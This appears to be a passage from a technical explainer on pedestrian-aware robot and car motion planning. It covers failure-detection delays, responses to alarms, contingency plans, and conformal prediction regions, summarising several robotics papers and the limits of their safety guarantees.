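| Detection delay | Car, hard braking | Car, gentle braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 10 metres | 29 metres | 1.5 metres |
| 0.9 seconds | 17 metres | 36 metres | 2.9 metres |
| 2.7 seconds | 35 metres | 54 metres | 6.5 metres |

With a detection delay of 0.9 seconds, the drone covers nearly two-thirds of its total stopping distance before it detects the failure, so faster detection would help it more than stronger braking. The car limited to gentle braking covers most of its stopping distance while slowing down. It needs to be able to brake harder in an emergency, or even an immediate alarm may be too late.

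Some monitors are slower still. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a robot that uses a model that processes images and text to recognise and explain hazards. It was correct in 114 of 125 trials, but an alert took 2.5 to 25.2 seconds. A person walking at one metre per second would cover at least 2.5 metres in that time. Such a system might warn the robot in time about scaffolding further along its route, but not about someone who has just turned towards the robot.

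Farid and colleagues suggest requiring more than one anomaly before raising an alarm, to avoid reacting to chance. If successive checks were independent, requiring two anomalies in a row would cut the false alarm rate in their test from 8.4% to 0.7% and raise the miss rate from 7.9% to about 15%. About 81% of alarms would then be real. Successive checks are usually related, so the improvement would be smaller. If the checks are half a second apart, the car also travels another 5 metres before it responds.

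### What the robot should do after an alarm

The best response depends on how reliable the alarm is and how much the response disrupts the robot's task. Slowing down is often a reasonable response to a weak alarm. With a detection delay of 0.9 seconds, a car that slows from 10 to 5 metres per second reduces its stopping distance from 17 to 7 metres. Driving at the lower speed for five seconds delays it by only 2.5 seconds. An unfamiliar-input alarm could justify slowing down before anyone has done anything unexpected.

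Stopping has greater drawbacks, particularly when most alarms are false. If a car braked hard at every alarm from the quantile detector, 72% of those stops would be unnecessary, and some might cause the vehicle behind to hit it. Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking in the car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe partly because of this kind of problem.

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) gives an example of a cautious rule that causes many unnecessary stops. The paper's simplest rule stopped the robot based on people's sideways distance from it. With exact positions from pedestrian recordings, the rule missed none of 73,026 unsafe events, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were necessary. Robots stood still with nobody inside the danger distance 22% to 52% of the time.

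False alarms can be hard to identify from a robot's logs. If the robot slows down and no collision follows, the alarm may have been unnecessary, or slowing down may have prevented a collision. *Physical AI* warns against counting an alarm as false just because the response to it worked. Engineers need independent evidence, such as a simulation of what would have happened if the robot had not slowed down.

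A drone can stop by hovering, which removes its contribution to the closing speed but leaves it in the person's path. Backing away helps only if the drone can fly faster than the person is walking and has free space behind it. Climbing may be better, but it takes time and requires enough room above the person's head.

A contingency plan avoids having to find an escape after the alarm. The planner computes a main path and a backup that share the same first stretch, and the robot switches to the backup if the forecast fails. For this to work, the backup must still be available when the alarm arrives:

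$$t_{\text{shared}} \ge t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}}$$

where $t_{\text{shared}}$ is the time between the person's deviation and the point where the paths separate. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a place where a pedestrian might step out, and its backup is to brake hard. With a detection delay of 0.9 seconds, it has to be able to start the backup as late as 11 metres after she deviates and still have about 6 metres in which to stop.

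Such a plan restricts the robot less than always driving as if the worst will happen, because the robot follows the backup only after an alarm. It can still fail if the pedestrian moves in a way the backup doesn't allow for, or if the monitor detects the movement too late. Testing it therefore requires running the predictor, monitor and planner together. Guo and Su tested their 2025 monitor only up to the alarm and left fallback manoeuvres to future work.

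## Prediction regions with a stated error rate, and when the guarantee fails

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to draw a region around each new forecast. Under stated assumptions, people end up outside the region no more often than a rate the engineers choose, such as 5%. The planner then keeps the robot out of the region. The method works with any predictor, including one that outputs a single path, and it doesn't assume that errors are Gaussian. A poor predictor gets a larger region. Conformal prediction also leaves the network unchanged, unlike training a Gaussian predictor to be calibrated.

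### From past errors to a radius

Engineers start with recordings that they didn't use to train the predictor. For each recorded person, they measure the distance between the forecast position and the actual one at a chosen moment, such as two seconds ahead. They sort these errors and take the $k$-th smallest as the radius of the region:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of errors, $\delta$ is the chosen error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and a 5% error rate, $k$ is $100 \times 0.95$, or 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the region is a circle of that radius around the forecast position.

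The formula works because the new error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are sorted from smallest to largest, provided the new person is like the people in the recordings. The new error lies within the radius if it takes one of the first 95 places, which has a probability of 95%.

A planner needs regions for several future moments. If it uses ten, each with a 5% error rate, the chance that the person leaves at least one of them could be as high as 50%. Giving each region a 0.5% error rate keeps that chance at or below 5%, however the errors are related, but takes more data. The formula now requires at least 199 past errors, and with exactly 199 the radius is the largest of them. With 198, the radius would have to be the 199th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so only a region that covers every position would meet the guarantee.

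The engineers can instead record one number per person, the largest of the ten errors after dividing each by a typical error for that moment. They can then apply the full 5% error rate to this number, so 19 recordings are enough.

### When past errors are no guide to the next one

The guarantee requires past and new errors to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors from people drawn independently from the same population meet this condition, but successive errors from one person's walk generally don't, because each closely resembles the one before.

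An unusual pedestrian also breaks the assumption. Suppose the 99 errors come from adults walking across a square, and the robot then meets a boy running at 3 metres per second. If his predicted speed is 1.5 metres per second, the prediction will be off by 3 metres after two seconds. That error will almost certainly be the largest of the 100, rather than equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the 5% rate doesn't apply to him.

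The guarantee also fails when people react to the robot. Recordings made without a robot don't show anyone stopping because one was approaching. Recording people again with the robot present helps only while the robot keeps driving the same way. Suppose it passes people at one metre and they jump aside, which causes large prediction errors. The engineers widen the regions, the robot starts passing at two metres, and people stop reacting. The regions are now wider than necessary, but if the engineers shrink them, the robot will pass closer and people will jump aside again.

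### A planner with a guarantee for the whole trip

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these regions into a planner. At each step, it looks for the cheapest path that satisfies

$$\lVert x_\tau - \hat y_\tau \rVert \ge d_{\text{safe}} + C_\tau$$

for each moment $\tau$ up to the prediction horizon. Here $x_\tau$ is the robot's planned position, $\hat y_\tau$ is the person's forecast position, $C_\tau$ is the radius of the region and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required distance. If the person is anywhere inside the region, the robot is at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ away. The robot follows the first step of the path and then plans again.

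Lindemann and colleagues divide the error rate by the number of steps in the whole trip. For a 5% error rate, they prove that the robot has at least a 95% probability of keeping the required distance at every step. At each step, the proof uses only the prediction region for the next step. The regions for later steps help the robot avoid places from which it would have no safe path.

The proof assumes that the planner finds a path satisfying the constraint at every step, so it doesn't cover a robot that freezes. It also assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people walk. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption may fail when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian.

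They first tested the method on simulated groups of three pedestrians, with 2,000 recordings for calibration and 20-step trips lasting 2.5 seconds. The pedestrians stayed inside all the regions in 498 of 500 test recordings, or 99.6%, well above the guaranteed 95%. Dividing the error rate probably explains much of this excess caution, because a forecast that is wrong at one moment is usually wrong at the next, and the method counts these overlapping errors separately.

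The other test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car crossing a junction among four pedestrians. The car broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs, while the guarantee allows five. But the researchers had made three practical changes to the method:

- They divided the 5% by 30 although the trip had 60 steps, because they had too few recordings. Over the whole trip, the permitted errors therefore add up to 10%.
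- For each distance into the future, they used the smallest radius they had calculated for any time in the trip.
- They let the planner break the distance constraint at a cost, so that it would always find a path.

The theorem doesn't cover the planner with these changes, so the result is evidence that the approach can work in practice, but it doesn't test the guarantee. In both experiments, the test pedestrians also came from the same simulation as the calibration recordings, so the errors were exchangeable by design and no pedestrian behaved in a new way.

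### Widening the region after a miss

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, avoid the need for exchangeable errors by adjusting the region while the robot is moving. Their software chooses the radius from recent errors using a working error rate $\delta_t$, which it updates after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t)$$

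where $\delta$ is the target rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the last region and 0 otherwise. A lower working rate gives a larger region.

Suppose the target rate and the starting rate are both 5%, and the step size is 0.05. Each miss then lowers the working rate by 4.75 percentage points, and each success raises it by 0.25. One miss takes the rate from 5% to 0.25%, and it takes 19 successes to return it to 5%. Two misses in a row take it below zero, at which point the region covers every position and the next step can't be a miss.

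This limits the number of misses $M$ in $T$ steps:

$$\frac{M}{T} \le \delta + \frac{\delta_0 + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the starting rate. For 100 steps, the last term is $0.1/5$, or 2 percentage points, so at most 7% of the steps can be misses. The limit on how far the average can fall below the target is much looser, at $(1-\delta_0+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, or 20 points. A two-sided guarantee therefore places the average error only within 20 percentage points of the target. All of that extra looseness is on the cautious side, where the regions may be far larger than necessary. After 1,000 steps, the two margins shrink to 0.2 and 2 points.

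The bound holds for any sequence of errors, including those from unusual pedestrians and from people reacting to the robot. But it doesn't limit when the misses happen, so they can cluster when the robot most needs correct regions. Suppose someone walks normally for 40 time steps without a miss, which raises the working rate from 5% to 15% and shrinks the region. If they then turn sharply, there can be four misses in a row before the working rate falls below zero. At ten time steps a second, four seconds of normal walking would be followed by 0.4 seconds of wrong regions.

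The bound also applies only to forecasts one step ahead. The regions for later steps adapt late, because the software has to wait before it can test those forecasts.

A region covering every position would leave the robot nowhere to go. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the radius at the largest error physically possible in one step, which makes the region similar to a reachable set. They also stop the working rate from going below zero. This discards part of the record of past misses, so the bound no longer follows exactly.

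Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each target error rate. With a 5% target, the drone always avoided the frisbee when the planner found a solution, and its average distance from the frisbee was 55% of that under an earlier method. But the planner found a solution in 80.9% of cases, compared with 90.3% for the earlier method and 97.6% for one that assumed Gaussian errors. They attribute this to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. Their safety theorem assumes that a solution always exists, so it doesn't apply to the remaining 19%.

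### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a program that removes unsafe actions from the planner's options. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents one for robots whose own position is uncertain. The shield draws adaptive regions around pedestrians for the next three steps, then works backwards from the last step to find the positions from which the robot can still stay out of every region. It blocks any action that might take the robot to any other position.

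Because the regions are adaptive, the shield can respond to any kind of shift, but it controls only the long-run average error rate. It needs a trained predictor, a model of how the robot moves and the exact positions of all the pedestrians, but no calibration recordings from the new place.

The researchers replayed recordings of pedestrians while a simulated robot moved across a grid. The table shows the share of time the robot kept the required distance in the largest crowd from each set of recordings, averaged over 100 runs. The target was 95%.

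| Planner | ETH, 65 people | Hotel, 55 people | GC, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 87.2% | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| Shield that treats forecasts as exact | 94.3% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| Shield with adaptive regions | 96.7% | 98.2% | 95.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the shield itself, but in the ETH and GC crowds the robot met the target only with the adaptive regions. In the GC crowd, it took 74 seconds to reach its destination, compared with 40 without a shield.

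The robot was required to stay at least half a grid cell away from everyone. With 200 people, it did so 95.1% of the time on average, but its smallest distance from anyone during a run averaged only a quarter of a cell. In a typical run, then, it came too close to at least one person.

### Falling back on the reachable set

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when to stop relying on the forecast. Ten small networks each forecast the pedestrian's next position, and the software measures the spread of their forecasts. It raises an alarm if the spread exceeds the 97th smallest of 100 past values, each taken from a different recorded walk. The planner then ignores the forecast and avoids everywhere the person could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second.

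The method covers shifts that make the networks disagree. It requires calibration recordings of ordinary walking and a correct limit on how fast people can move. Conformal prediction guarantees only the false alarm rate, which here is about 4% per check, so the software may still miss unfamiliar behaviour.

In the simulation, a car approached a pedestrian crossing the road. In 10 of each planner's 20 runs, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car, as someone might to stage an accident for an insurance claim.

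| Planner | Got past the ordinary pedestrian | Avoided the running pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast of the ten networks | 70% of runs | No |
| Lindemann and colleagues | 60% of runs | No |
| Reachable set only | Never | Yes |
| Forecast with reachable-set fallback | 60% of runs | Yes |

When the car didn't get past the ordinary pedestrian, it stayed behind and hit no one. The planner from Lindemann and colleagues failed against the running pedestrian because its prediction regions were based on people who walked normally. This is direct evidence that a region with a valid 5% error rate can fail when someone behaves differently, although the pedestrian's behaviour was deliberately extreme.

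The detector raised false alarms in 12 of 270 checks (4.4%) and recognised the unusual behaviour in 210 of 230 (91.3%). All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian started running, two in every run. Since the checks were about 0.2 seconds apart, the car needed roughly half a second to react. With the car moving at 10 metres per second and the person running towards it at 4.5, the gap would close by about 7 metres in that time.

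Contreras and colleagues also tested a version of the detector on Trajectron++, using the spread of the model's own forecasts instead of an ensemble. It flagged 211 of 230 altered pedestrian tracks, but also 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary ones. This false-alarm rate is well above 4% because a single alarm at any moment flagged the whole track.

### Calibrating for conditions the robot can measure

If errors depend on something the robot can measure, such as traffic density, engineers can calibrate the regions for its current value. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, trained a diffusion model to generate realistic prediction errors for each value. The robot measures the current value, generates several hundred artificial errors and calculates a radius $C$ from them. It then adds a margin in case the artificial errors differ from the real ones:

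$$C_{\text{robust}} = C + \Delta(r)$$

where $r$ is an upper limit on how different the two distributions are and $\Delta(r)$ is the extra radius this requires.

This covers shifts that follow the measured quantity and any remaining difference within the limit $r$. Engineers have to know which quantity matters and collect recordings over a range of its values. They also need a reliable value for $r$, which they can estimate from recordings in the new conditions or, less directly, in similar ones. A man who suddenly runs into the road when traffic density is normal falls outside the guarantee unless the margin is large enough.

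The test used a simulated corridor with two other moving agents, whose speeds and destinations differed from those in the original calibration data. The robot inferred the conditions from how fast the agents moved sideways. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five sets of conditions and tested it on those and five others. With the added margin, the prediction regions reached their 90% target in all ten, and the robot had almost no collisions. Artificial errors without the margin still led to some safety violations, as did the fixed regions from Lindemann and colleagues. Frequent replanning reduced collisions even when the regions were wrong.

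Generating the artificial errors is fairly slow. Planning alone took about 0.042 seconds per step, but with 500 to 1,000 errors the total could approach half a second, longer than the 0.125 seconds each simulation step represented. Rahaman and colleagues leave people's reactions to the robot, and conditions that change repeatedly during a trip, to future work.

### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

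In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties. The network receives the forecast for each person and the radius of the adaptive region around it. Training limits how far the robot intrudes into these regions over a whole trip.

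In simulated crowds like those used for training, the robot collided in 2.93% of trips. The rate was 7.33% for a similar network without the prediction regions and 5.92% for one that received them as an input but had no limit on intrusion, so the limit seems to have helped more than the extra information. With both the regions and the limit, trips took 36% longer than with neither.

The quality of the predictor mattered surprisingly little. When Yao and colleagues replaced the neural predictor with one that extends each person's current velocity, the collision rate rose only to 3.73%. They also report that their method handled faster people, different walking behaviour and groups better than earlier methods did, and they demonstrated it on a real robot. But the network can still steer the robot into a prediction region, so the regions' error rate doesn't limit the collision rate.

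Planners can instead check every path before the robot follows it. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, let their planner propose a path that may cut into the regions, then test whether it stays clear of them. If it doesn't, the software tests a set of prepared alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the software records that it had no action it could certify. The guarantee includes these cases:

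$$\text{share of unsafe steps} \le \delta + r_T + \text{share missed} + \text{share uncertified}$$

where "missed" steps are those in which the tracker lost or never detected a relevant pedestrian, and $r_T$ is a margin that shrinks over time. If the tracker misses someone in 2% of steps and the robot has no certified action in 3%, a 5% target becomes a limit of 10% plus $r_T$. This margin shrinks very slowly. Going from 1,000 steps to a million only about halves it.

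The regions can also become large in crowds, because the software combines everyone's errors into one number and uses it as the radius of each person's region. This number is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so if the forecasts for nine people are each off by 0.3 metres, the combined error is 0.9 metres. Guo and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot, and report a good balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

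Changing the shape of the regions could free up some space. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circles with ellipses, because forecasts are often less accurate in one direction than in another. If errors reach 1 metre along a person's path but only 0.4 metres to the side, a circle has to cover 3.1 square metres, while an ellipse covers 1.3.

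### What a 5% error rate means for one pedestrian

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees an error rate only on average, across many encounters and many possible sets of calibration recordings. A robot uses only one set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With 99 past errors and a 5% target, the region's true error rate has about a 9% chance of being above 8%. With 999 past errors, that chance is negligible.

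Even when the errors are exchangeable and the average error rate is exactly right, the misses can all fall on the same kind of person, as in the earlier example of a calibrated predictor that was wrong every time somebody turned. If running children make up 4% of the people both in the recordings and on the street, a region with a 5% error rate can miss every one of them.

An adaptive guarantee applies to the average error rate over time. At a 5% error rate, the regions can be wrong for three minutes in every hour, and the guarantee allows those minutes to coincide with the robot's closest encounters. Most misses are harmless because the robot is elsewhere, but misses may be more common when it is close, because people react to it then. Rahaman and colleagues criticise adaptive methods for guaranteeing only this average. Their own guarantee is stronger because it covers every step of a trip,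 but it is still an average over trips and provides little assurance for a particular person on one of them.

Engineers can get closer to a guarantee for an individual by calibrating separately for each group the robot can recognise. With 19 recordings of children, they could set a region with a 5% error rate for children at one future moment. With 199, they could cover ten moments by dividing the 5% among them. The rate would then hold for children on average, but not necessarily for a child chasing a ball. Covering that case would take separate recordings of children running after something, which are much harder to collect.
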